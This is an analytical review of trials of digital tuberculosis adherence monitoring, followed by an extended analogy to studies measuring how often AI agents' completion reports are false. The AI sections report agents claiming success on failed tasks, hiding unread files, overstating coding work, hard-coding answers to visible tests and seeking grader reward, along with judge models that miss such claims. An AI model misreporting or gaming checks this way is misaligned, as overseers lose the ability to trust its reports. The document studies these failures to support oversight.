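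Some evidence fits this explanation. The boxes with alarms recorded 9.0 "quick openings" per month of treatment, presumably those too short to count as a dose, compared with 6.7 in the control group. Some patients may have opened the box just to stop the noise. Against this, Liu and colleagues point to their earlier study, in which box openings agreed closely with the colour of patients' urine. That agreement supports the box in general, but it doesn't show that boxes are equally accurate with and without an alarm.

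A difference in how patients used the box is a simpler explanation than patients safely missing a quarter of their doses, and it would leave outcomes unchanged however harmful missed doses are. Urine tests in both groups could have shown which explanation was right, and Liu and colleagues recommend them for future trials. They also note that the silent box may have encouraged some control patients to take their pills. If so, the comparison would understate the benefit over ordinary care.

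### Same-day records in five more countries

In the five-country trials of pillboxes and medication labels, staff could see a gap in a patient's record on the day it appeared. The planned response began with reminders and phone calls and could end with a home visit. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation, the Dutch organisation that led the research, summarises a *Lancet* paper on 23,483 patients in four of the countries in *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025). Tadesse, Sahile and colleagues (2024) report the fifth trial in *Cluster-randomized trial of digital adherence technologies and differentiated care*. It followed 3,858 patients in Ethiopia for 12 months and also counted recurrences.

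The table gives odds ratios for a poor outcome. A value above 1 means poor outcomes were more common where clinics used the devices. The other columns come from the process evaluation by Madden and colleagues.

| Country | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Patients at intervention clinics who started on a device | Home visits logged per 100 device users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.13 (0.72–1.78) | 62% | 0.6 |
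| Tanzania | 1.49 (0.99–2.23) | 66% | 25 |
| South Africa | 1.19 (0.88–1.60) | 74% | 8 |
| Ukraine | 1.15 (0.83–1.59) | 55% | 0.4 |
| Ethiopia, pillbox | 1.04 (0.74–1.45) | Not comparable | 0.8 |
| Ethiopia, labels | 1.14 (0.83–1.61) | Not comparable | 0 |

All six estimates are above 1, although every confidence interval includes 1. The precision-weighted average of the first four is about 1.22 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.46). This is weak evidence of harm, because the interval barely excludes 1 and the four health systems differ a great deal. But the average makes it unlikely that the trials were just too small to detect a worthwhile benefit.

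Many patients at the intervention clinics in those four countries never started on a device, but the analysis included them, which would dilute any benefit. Low uptake can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tadesse and colleagues enrolled only patients who had agreed to take part, and their results were similar when they analysed only people who had followed the trial's procedures.

Staff rarely made home visits, the last stage of the planned response. In Ethiopia, the Philippines and Ukraine, they logged 31 visits among 6,204 device users. Health workers blamed staff shortages and, in Ukraine, the war. Some patients gave a false address because they didn't want a visit to reveal their illness to their family, and others had no fixed address. Automatic reminders were far more common, averaging between 31 and 61 per patient in the four countries that used them.

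Staff in Tanzania made far more visits than staff elsewhere, yet Tanzania had the highest odds ratio, so we cannot conclude that more visits would have been enough. Community health workers there already visited patients before the trial, so patients at the control clinics may have received much the same support. If so, the trial could not measure what the visits achieved.

Control patients received standard care, which KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation describes as typically involving direct observation at home or in a clinic in the four countries. Similar outcomes could therefore mean that the devices replaced a more burdensome form of supervision without making treatment less successful, and the foundation stresses their convenience and lower cost. This is a reasonable case for offering the devices, but it does not show that they are equally safe, because the confidence intervals extend to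 increases in the odds of a poor outcome of 59% in Ukraine and 123% in Tanzania.

### Large benefits in Kenya and Tibet

*Digital Health Support in Treatment for Tuberculosis* (Yoeli, 2019) reports a trial of a phone service called Keheala at 17 clinics in Nairobi. The service texted patients each day to ask them to confirm that they had taken their pills. If they didn't answer, it sent two more messages an hour apart. If they still didn't answer, members of the study team who had completed tuberculosis treatment messaged and phoned them. If that also got no response, the clinic received a notification.

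Treatment was unsuccessful for 24 of the 569 patients with the service (4.2%) and 70 of the 535 without it (13.1%). Liu and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to fewer patients being lost to follow-up.

The Kenyan patients confirmed taking their pills on an average of 60% of days, close to the 58% of doses that Ugandan patients reported by calling 99DOTS. Since 96% of the Kenyan patients avoided an unsuccessful outcome, they probably took their pills on many of the days they didn't confirm. A programme can apparently use even a poor proxy to help patients if a missing signal leads to contact with someone who knows what the treatment is like.

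Other parts of the service may also have contributed. It sent weekly encouragement and ran a contest in which patients who reported at least 90% of their doses entered a "winner's circle". The contest may have motivated people to take their pills, but it also gave them a reason to report pills they had not taken. The trial compared the whole service with standard care, so it can't show which part worked.

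A second trial of Keheala could help answer this. It enrolled 16,146 people and compared the platform with text reminders, messages meant to change behaviour, and standard care, according to MIT's *Behavior Change and Digital Health Interventions for Improved TB Treatment Outcomes*. If the platform reduced unsuccessful outcomes more than text reminders did, that would suggest the benefit came from contact with people or from some other feature that reminders lack. The first trial took place in a single city, so confidence in its result will depend heavily on the outcomes of the second.

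The Tibetan trial had a more explicit rule for patients in difficulty. *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors* (Wei, Hicks and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which randomised 278 patients in six counties. The intervention group received a pillbox that reported each opening to their doctors in real time, a free data plan, and an app for talking to health workers. A relative or other supporter learned to help them use it. The control group received a silent box.

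If a patient missed more than three doses in a row, refused to continue, or worried either doctor for another reason, the village doctor called every day by video or audio. The calls stopped once the patient had taken more than three consecutive doses. Only 2 of 142 patients needed daily calls in the first month, but 44 of 141 did by the sixth month. Of the 102 patients who needed video calls, 93 received them, and the rest received audio calls because the signal was poor. The response was much more reliable than in the Chinese trial by Liu and colleagues, where about half the patients who should have moved to observed therapy did so.

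Treatment succeeded for 94% of patients in the intervention group and 73% in the control group, while 2.8% and 21.6% dropped out. According to box records, which doctors checked against empty blister packs, patients missed 8% of doses in the intervention group and 29% in the control group. That difference is only slightly larger than the one in the earlier Chinese trial, which found no change in outcomes. So an improvement in box openings of roughly this size can come with a large change in outcomes or none.

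The Tibetan data also suggest that silent boxes were less accurate. Box records disagreed with the blister packs for 11 of the 134 control patients (8%), whose boxes were silent, and 3 of the 142 intervention patients (2%). But a discrepancy in 8% of patients is far too small to explain the difference in recorded doses. Wei and colleagues did not test urine, because it was not feasible there, and they acknowledge that patients could have thrown pills away.

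Conditions in Tibet also left much more room for improvement. Wei, Hicks and colleagues (2019) report in *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial* that in 2016 only 38% of patients in the first two study districts completed treatment and 60% were lost to follow-up. Long journeys, severe weather and staff shortages made home visits difficult. A package that let a village doctor see patients by phone solved this problem, which was less acute in much of China.

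Three quarters of the patients in the trial had no detectable bacteria in their sputum at diagnosis, so for most of them "success" meant finishing the course rather than testing negative after treatment. The staff who recorded outcomes also knew which patients had received the package. The trial gives strong evidence that more patients stayed in treatment, but less direct evidence about whether more were cured.

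### A benefit in Uganda that disappeared when everyone was counted

In a Ugandan trial, Cattamanchi and colleagues introduced 99DOTS at 18 health facilities in random order, three each month, and compared patients who started treatment before and after the change. The main comparison, one of two that gave very different results, included all 1,913 eligible patients, whether or not they used 99DOTS. Treatment succeeded for 70.9% of patients before the change and 72.7% after it, and the adjusted odds ratio for success was 1.04 (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.58).

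After the change, only 463 of the 891 patients (52%) enrolled on 99DOTS within a month of starting treatment. A second, per-protocol analysis, which keeps only people who received the care the trial planned for them, compared these users with patients treated before the change. Treatment succeeded in 86.6% of users and 70.5% of the earlier patients, and the odds ratio rose to 2.89.

The patients left out of the second analysis explain much of the difference. Treatment succeeded for 247 (58%) of the 428 who did not enrol in time, well below the rate before the change. Most had no regular access to a phone. Another 28 had died or dropped out before they could enrol, while the comparison group still included patients who died or dropped out just as early.

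If 99DOTS had raised success by 16 percentage points among its users, as the second analysis suggests, success among all patients should have risen by about 8 points. The adjusted rise was 0.65 points, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 8.55, so a real 16-point benefit among users is barely compatible with the main result. More likely, most 99DOTS users would have done well without it, and Cattamanchi and colleagues advise reading the second analysis that way.

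A small trial in Peru followed the same pattern. Its monitor texted patients who had not opened the box on time, then texted a relative if the box stayed closed. Liu and colleagues report that treatment succeeded for 48 of 49 patients who used the monitor as planned and 45 of 53 who received standard care. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included four patients who had withdrawn from the monitor group, two of them because of suspected misuse.

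### What set the successful trials apart

| Trial | How staff learned of a gap | Follow-up | No successful outcome, with and without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, China | At a monthly clinic visit | Extra visits planned but not made | 13% and 14% |
| Cattamanchi and colleagues, Uganda | Online, with reviews at refill visits | Automated check-ins and staff task lists incomplete | 27% and 29% |
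| Yoeli, Kenya | The same day | Messages and calls from former patients | 4% and 13% |
| Wei and colleagues, Tibet | In real time | Daily calls from village doctors | 6% and 27% |

Differences in how quickly staff received data can't fully explain the results, because staff in the five-country trials also had same-day data. Differences in how much room there was for improvement can't fully explain them either, because Ugandan patients had about as many unsuccessful outcomes before 99DOTS as the Tibetan control group did, and 99DOTS did not reduce them.

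The best-supported explanation is that patients in Kenya and Tibet could expect a person to contact them soon after a gap appeared in their records. The main gain in both trials was that fewer people dropped out, and dropping out is what such contact would be most likely to prevent. Still, no trial randomised the human response separately from the reminders, app, contest or family support. The countries compared also had very different patients and health services, and in Kenya the study team made the calls rather than busy clinics.

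### More patients to call than callers

Even Keheala could not phone everyone who qualified. Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, analysed data from the Kenyan service and found that on an average day, eight times as many patients were eligible for a call as staff could phone. Staff were told to prioritise anyone who had not confirmed a dose for 48 hours. This rule did not rank the patients in this large group, most of whom did not receive a call.

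Baek and colleagues used past records to rank patients for calls. For each patient, their method predicts how often the person will confirm doses in future if someone calls today, and how often if nobody does. Staff then call the patients with the largest difference between the two predictions. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, this matched the confirmation rate of the 48-hour rule with less than half of the 26 daily calls. A simpler method that tried to increase only the next day's confirmations needed about three fewer calls a day than the rule.

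The ranking is weak because it is designed to increase confirmations rather than pills taken or patients cured. A patient who takes every pill but forgets to reply may start replying after one call, and the method would count that as a large gain. Someone who has decided to give up treatment may ignore the call and drop down the list. The ranking could therefore direct calls away from the people at greatest risk while the confirmation rate improves. A programme would need to compare the ranking with urine tests or treatment outcomes before relying on it.

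### How programmes changed course

China responded by seeking faster data. According to Liu and colleagues, its national tuberculosis programme planned to extend medication monitors across the country during the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan, this time with real-time functions. They justify the plan by recorded adherence in two trials and experience in 138 counties, not by better treatment outcomes. Real-time data would let a doctor notice that a patient has stopped coming to the clinic, but would not fix the trial's other fault, which was that doctors who learned of a problem did not visit more often.

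Wei and colleagues write that Tibet's tuberculosis programme has adopted the monitor and app, and that the local government pays for every patient to have access to them and to the other forms of support. Family training and daily calls may be harder to keep funding than the monitors, but they distinguish Tibet's approach most clearly from the earlier Chinese trial.

The text-message system for medication labels had so many problems that researchers ended the label part of the South African trial early and moved the clinics to pillboxes. At clinics assigned to labels, 736 of the 812 patients who started on a device (91%) received a pillbox from the beginning. Of the 74 patients in the whole trial who started on labels, 26 later switched. The South African odds ratio is therefore almost entirely a result for pillboxes, and provides little evidence of how patients would have fared with labels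 that worked.

India was already using 99DOTS widely before there was strong evidence on outcomes. When Cattamanchi and colleagues published their Ugandan trial in 2021, they wrote that nobody had yet rigorously evaluated 99DOTS in any country. They concluded that it could be an alternative to direct observation for willing patients who have a phone, but they did not find that introducing it improves results for a whole population.

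This fits WHO's cautious position on digital monitors. WHO also judges tuberculosis programmes by treatment success, which includes patients who completed the course without a final test showing they were cured. Liu and colleagues call this a poor indicator of care, because programmes often lack good evidence that the patients they record as completing treatment took their pills. They propose that trials measure both adherence and outcomes, using a device of proven accuracy for all participants.

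### Urine tests in routine care

The Ethiopian SELFTB trial shows what a direct check can add. *Effectiveness of a digital medication event reminder and monitor device* reports that researchers in Addis Ababa randomised 114 patients for the first two months of treatment. Half received 15 days of pills at a time in an electronic box. The other half were supposed to take their pills at the clinic every day in front of a health worker.

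Recorded adherence was 99.0% in both groups, but their urine test results differed. Eleven of the 57 patients under observation had at least one test with no sign of isoniazid, compared with 2 of the 57 who used the box. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Much of the "observed" treatment took place without an observer. Health workers let 29 of the 57 patients take some doses home, for between 3 and 15 days at a time. These made up 1,004 of the group's 3,420 doses, or 29%, and were counted as taken unless a pill count suggested otherwise. If none of them had been counted, average adherence under observation would have been 78%. When the researchers left out the take-home doses, patients with a negative urine test also had fewer doses on record, which suggests that some of the take-home doses were missed.

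Even so, the tests don't prove that the box was better than true observation. Patients with a box came in every 15 days and had their urine tested at those visits, so they could have made sure to take a pill beforehand. The trial was also too small to detect a modest difference in outcomes. After two months, no bacteria were visible in the sputum of 98% of the observed patients and 100% of those with a box, and only one patient, from the box group, had dropped out.

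SELFTB shows that ordinary clinics can test urine regularly. Staff obtained 443 of the 456 planned samples, or 97%. At the US$10 per kit that Subbaraman and colleagues paid in India, the kits would cost about US$4,430, or roughly US$340 for each of the 13 people with a negative result. In the Indian home-visit study, where about 12% of patients tested negative at a single visit, the kits would cost about US$80 for each such person, plus the cost of the visits.

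Testing only flagged patients would cost less. If clinics had tested just the 201 Indian patients who had stopped calling, the kits would have cost about US$46 for each of the 44 people whose urine contained no isoniazid, but staff would have missed the other 28. Health workers could also use a urine test instead of asking patients whether they took yesterday's pill, since asking often failed to identify those who had not. Whether this would improve outcomes depends on what staff do after a negative result. The Argentine trial in which patients photograph their own urine tests may help answer that question, because treatment supporters follow up on the results.

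## How far AI agents' reports diverge from the work they did

People who delegate work to AI agents usually learn the result from signals that can arrive even if the agent didn't do the work. Several studies from 2026 compared these signals with direct checks, so we can calculate the same error rates for agents as for 99DOTS and pillboxes.

| Cheap signal | What it leaves open | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
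| A completion claim in the agent's final message | Whether the agent did what the message describes | Comparing the message with a log of the agent's actions |
| A status field that the agent sets to "success" or "fail" | Whether the task is finished | An end-state check of the files, database or objects the agent was meant to change |
| Passing the tests that the agent can see | Whether the work holds up in other cases | Hidden tests |
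| Approval by a second AI model | Whether that model examined the result or only a description of it | Inspection by an expert |

Some of these signals carry no information. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined four agent designs that write a status to a database when they stop. Two of them write "success" regardless of what happened.

### Robot tasks

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on operating simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks included standing up a row of dominoes and finding a coin under one of four shells. Each agent made 1,950 attempts, five at every task through each of 13 control interfaces. The figures on completion claims come from the first of each five attempts, or 390 per agent. An attempt ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up,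 or ran out of time or turns. A separate program then judged success from the recorded positions of the objects.

Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. Specificity is the remaining share of failures, which is 18% for Claude Code and 29% for Codex. The other percentages that Bai and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Claude Code claimed completion | Claude Code made no claim | Codex claimed completion | Codex made no claim |
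|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 273 | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| Task failed | 96 | 21 | 78 | 32 |

Both agents claimed completion every time they succeeded, so sensitivity was 100%. Youden's index was 0.18 for Claude Code and 0.29 for Codex, somewhat below 99DOTS's 0.31. Most errors in the 99DOTS record were false flags, but the agents' only errors were completion claims on failed attempts. A supervisor who inspected only the 53 attempts without a claim would find a failure every time but would miss the 174 failures that the agents claimed to have completed.

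Across 23 of the tasks, Claude Code made 70% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way. Looking did not always prevent a false claim. In one attempt, Codex mentioned that a domino had fallen over and still declared the task complete.

Specificity can also fall while an agent improves. In a smaller comparison of 90 attempts per method, Claude Code failed 38 times when it commanded one movement at a time and 22 times when it wrote short programs. It made 27 false claims with the first method and 19 with the second. Specificity fell from 29% to 14% because failures fell by a larger proportion than false claims did. Someone choosing by specificity alone would pick the first method, despite its additional failures and false claims.

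### File reviews

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model did each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

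The researchers used logs to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Although every set of files was small enough for the models to take in at once, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (68%).

| Final report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% |
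| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 20% |

Specificity is therefore 20% if silence counts as a claim of completeness, and 47% if only explicit false claims count. The 20% figure seems more useful, because a person who asked for a review of all the files would probably take silence to mean that the agent had read them all. By that standard, every model's reports were misleading in most of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

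Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32% of them in reviews where they opened every file, 58% in reviews they falsely claimed were complete, and 77% in reviews where they admitted a gap. Admissions therefore pointed to the weakest reviews, but they were rare, and more than half of all the missed defects were in reviews where the agent hid the gap.

These rates would probably be lower for simpler work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, after finding that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. The study also measured only specificity, so it did not check whether agents that had opened every file reported doing so. The ingestible sensor studies, by contrast, measured only sensitivity.

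### Customer service and personal apps

Advani analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, using models from eight families. In this test, simulated customers ask an agent to change a flight, return a purchase or fix a phone, and an end-state check shows whether the agent made the required changes. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In its closing message, the agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%), acknowledged a problem in 753 (44%) and was ambiguous in 361 (21%). Specificity was therefore 44% if the ambiguous messages count as claims of success, and 64% if they count as acknowledging a problem.

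The problem is hard to notice from completion claims alone, because 82% of the runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended in a claim of completion, only about 7% of claims would be false. Similarly, 7% of the Indian patients who had called 99DOTS had no isoniazid in their urine. In both cases, most positive reports are right mainly because most runs succeed and most patients take their medicine.

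The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. By setting, it was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device. A false claim may be harder to sustain when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings gave the customer that ability.

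The second test, AppWorld, involves simulated apps for email, payments and music. Its results come from older models such as GPT-4o. The agent set a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them that status was "success", so specificity was 24%. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without setting a status, so the 24% applies only to runs with a reported status. A supervisor could treat a missing status as a warning.

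| Study | Failed or incomplete runs | Reported as such (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 117 | 18% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 110 | 29% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 | 20% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 1,730 | 44–64% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 | 24% |

Every result except the one from tau2-bench is far below the 61% that Thomas and colleagues measured for 99DOTS. The differences between the rows are weak evidence of which agents are more honest, because the tasks, models and definitions of a false report also differ.

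### Reports from everyday coding

Benchmarks can't show how often agents give developers false reports in everyday work. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent did. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them (about 3,600) the agent had misreported its own work.

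That percentage is not a rate of false reports, because a false report that the developer believed would leave no objection in the log. Clinic staff likewise have no reason to investigate a patient with a full dosing calendar. Tang and colleagues also found that developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections were about misreporting. False reports may have declined more slowly than other problems, or developers may have learned to look for them.

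Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and compared each with the log of the work it described. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim conflicted with the log or went beyond what it supported.

A report usually makes several claims, so the rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in that test, or 21%, were unfaithful. One unfaithful claim is enough for a whole report to count as unfaithful, so the difference between 37% and 21% resembles the difference between counting patients who missed a dose and counting missed doses. Some of the unfaithful claims were minor. An agent in a related sample created four new files, which took a list of pending tasks from 6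 items to 10, but it miscounted and reported that the list had grown to 14.

More often, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported when users challenged them, and 69% were overstatements of this kind. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, which the tests did not check, and the user found out because the original request still showed conflicts.

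### What the developers report

AI companies also measure how often their own models make false reports. Digital Applied (2026) describes one such test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

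This is a large improvement, but Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews (75%), a much higher rate. The most likely reason is that the two evaluations give the agent different evidence. A failed test appears in the log, and the agent only has to repeat it. Nothing in the log marks a file that the agent never opened, so to report accurately, the agent must compare what it did with what the user asked for. If this explanation is right, a model could do very well on Anthropic's evaluation and still hide omissions.

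Later results are mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often lies when instructed to. In an OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover more than false reports, and their number also depends on how well the monitor recognises each model's misbehaviour. All these results concern predecessors of the companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

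### When an agent reports that work is unfinished

So far, agents' reports of failure have been much more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE*, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), tests whether coding agents can build, extend or improve other agents to a customer's specification. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' logs, files and test feedback.

| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the agent's own records |
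|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

By contrast, only 22% of the patients in India who had stopped calling 99DOTS had no isoniazid in their urine. The difference comes mainly from sensitivity. Many patients take their pills without calling, but an agent can report a finished task with almost no effort, and in the robot tests both agents reported every task they finished. When sensitivity is close to 100%, there are hardly any false flags, however common success is.

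An agent's admission is also a different kind of evidence from a missing signal. The closest equivalent in tuberculosis treatment is a patient telling a researcher that they missed a dose in the past four days. Half of the patients who did so had no isoniazid in their urine.

None of the 21 admissions was contradicted, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents' admissions that are wrong still extends to about 16%. Another 14 runs ended without a final report.

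More of the work was probably unfinished than the nine contradicted claims suggest. The researchers counted a report as contradicted only if it conflicted with the agent's own records, and they did not count failures in later hidden tests. An agent that truthfully reported passing its visible tests could therefore have delivered something that didn't work.

### Passing the visible tests

This happened often in *AgentSWE*. When a coding agent had to build a new agent or add features to an existing one, it could see two sample cases, and the researchers kept six others hidden. In 11 runs, a newly built agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

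In the clearest example, an agent running Qwen3.6 had to build a tool that answers questions about databases. It wrote a program that recognised phrases from the two sample questions and ran queries prepared for them. The tool scored 96 on the visible cases and failed all six hidden ones.

Withholding the sample cases would not solve the problem. In a small experiment on two tasks, agents that saw two cases scored about 30 points higher on hidden cases than agents that saw none. Showing them two more cases did not improve scores on one task and lowered them on the other. Visible tests evidently help an agent understand what the customer wants, but passing tests it has already used this way is weak evidence that its work is good.

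Tests can also mislead in everyday work, even when no one has tailored the code to pass them. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a repaired plug-in with a stand-in for its host program. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung.

### Approval by a second model

A common way to check agents is to have another AI model read the log and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench, using several sets of instructions. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64. Giving the judges the full success criteria did not help.

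The judges also tended to rate a failed task as less complete when the agent admitted the failure than when it claimed success. They apparently took confident closing language as evidence of completion. A supervisor who relied on them would be more likely to accept failed work if the agent didn't admit the problems.

A much simpler program did better than the judge models. It counted words and phrases in the logs and learned which ones tended to accompany false claims. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half its flags were right. The best judge model found 13% with the same number of flags. But the program depends on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell from about 0.83 to below 0.7.

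Advani's judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Astra, and had it check individual claims against the log instead of judging the whole task. They tested both a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims and FaithDetector, a version with detailed guidance on the kinds of false claims agents make. In the table, sensitivity is the share of accurate claims that passed, and specificity is the share of unfaithful claims that the model flagged.

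| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 96% | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 98% | 87% | 91% |

FaithDetector may look slightly better here than it would elsewhere, because the same team wrote its guidance and decided which claims counted as unfaithful. But even the simple request produced useful flags, so Advani's results do not establish a limit on what current models can do.

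Bai and colleagues also found that a separate check caught most false claims. They gave GPT-6 Astra only the instructions and the last camera images that the robot-controlling agent had received. It identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, which Codex had made while running the same model. It also confirmed at least 95% of the true claims. These figures exclude six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, on which the judge rejected many true completions.

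A second model is less useful if it examines the wrong thing. In *AgentSWE*, a model graded the source code of the newly built agents without running it. Excluding agents built with Qwen3.6, it gave similar code scores to agents that scored zero on the hidden cases (44.2 points on average) and agents that scored above zero (45.8).

### Claims passed on from other agents

An agent can divide a large task among subagents, other agents that do parts of the work and report back. If the main agent includes their claims in its own report without checking them, it acts much like a health worker who enters a manual dose on the patient's word. The user sees one report and can't tell which parts the main agent verified. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

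How much confidence a claim deserves can depend on where it came from. In a case described by Yang and colleagues, a subagent suggested that one component of an audio player might not be receiving any sound. The main agent reported as fact that the component's output carried no audio data. Later checks did not establish whether that component was at fault.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose ten subagents each review part of a project, and each completes its part 90% of the time but always reports that it has finished. If their failures are independent, the whole review will be complete only 35% of the time, but the main agent will report it as complete every time.

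Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs with six models. Agents had to use subagents in half of the runs and were not allowed to in the other half. Agents with subagents opened every file more often, so delegation improved the work itself, which manual doses cannot do. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without. The experiment doesn't show whether the subagents made false claims or the main agents missed gaps in accurate ones.

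Agents modified by other agents can also make false claims. In *AgentSWE*, coding agents added features to existing agents in 33 runs. In 13 of these, the modified agent later reported a result that its own records contradicted. One declared its run complete although four of the five required kinds of output were empty.

### Errors in the direct checks

Hidden tests and end-state checks are better evidence than an agent's own report, but they are sometimes wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real programming problems, each with tests for checking whether a solution is correct. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited some of these tests and concluded in February 2026 that many rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value.

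A test that rejects correct work makes honest agents look dishonest. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports them all as complete, but also claims to have completed 10 of the 20 it failed. Its specificity is 50%, because it reports half of its failures correctly. If faulty tests reject 8 of the 80 correct solutions, the agent will appear to have failed 28 tasks and falsely claimed to have completed 18 of them. Its measured specificity will fall to 36%, although its behaviour is the same. False positives in the urine test distort the measured accuracy of 99DOTS in the same way.

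End-state checks can err in the other direction by accepting work that an expert would reject. Advani cites a study of an earlier version of the customer service test, which found that 27% to 78% of recorded successes breached procedure, such as by skipping a check that company policy required. The database looked right at the end, so the end-state check counted these runs as successes.

Some checks give different results when repeated. In one part of *AgentSWE*, coding agents tried to improve a working agent. *AgentSWE* tested the unmodified agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks, and the standard deviation of its scores ranged from 4.5 to 20.8 points out of 100, depending on the benchmark. On the least stable benchmark, a single test could therefore make an agent's accurate report of an improvement look false, or a false report look accurate.

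A check can also be accurate about each step and still miss that the whole task failed. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. These matched human judgements for 97% of grasps and 80% of placements. The agent claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed attempts without the checks, and in 13 of 16 when the checks showed it which actions had failed.

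## Where the comparison between patients and AI agents fails

The comparison between tuberculosis patients and AI agents is an analogy, and nobody has tested whether its lessons apply to agents. The formulas for sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that are correct do apply, because they work for any record that can be checked against the truth. The causes of error and the remedies may not apply, because they depend on how patients and agents behave and on what an overseer is allowed to do to each.

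### Training on the signal

Patients adapt to monitoring, for example by opening a pillbox just to stop the doctor's calls. But they also want to get well, so they have a reason to take the pills whatever the record shows.

An agent's behaviour may come partly from training on the record itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (which may be a set of tests or another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can't distinguish false completion claims from true ones, training can make false claims more frequent.

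Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks during training, claims completion on 50 and admits failure on the other 50. The grader accepts 30% of the false claims and gives credit for 10% of the admissions. If training scaled the frequency of each response by its average score, the next 100 failures would include 75 false claims and 25 admissions. Specificity would fall from 50% to 25%, although the agent would be no worse at the tasks.

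This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Here the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.2, so false claims rise by 25 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models. In an artificial example where only the quality of an action earned reward, a second trait that often accompanied quality also became more common. Confident completion claims could spread this way even if no grader rewards them, because they usually accompany successful work.

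*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to do whatever they believe the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

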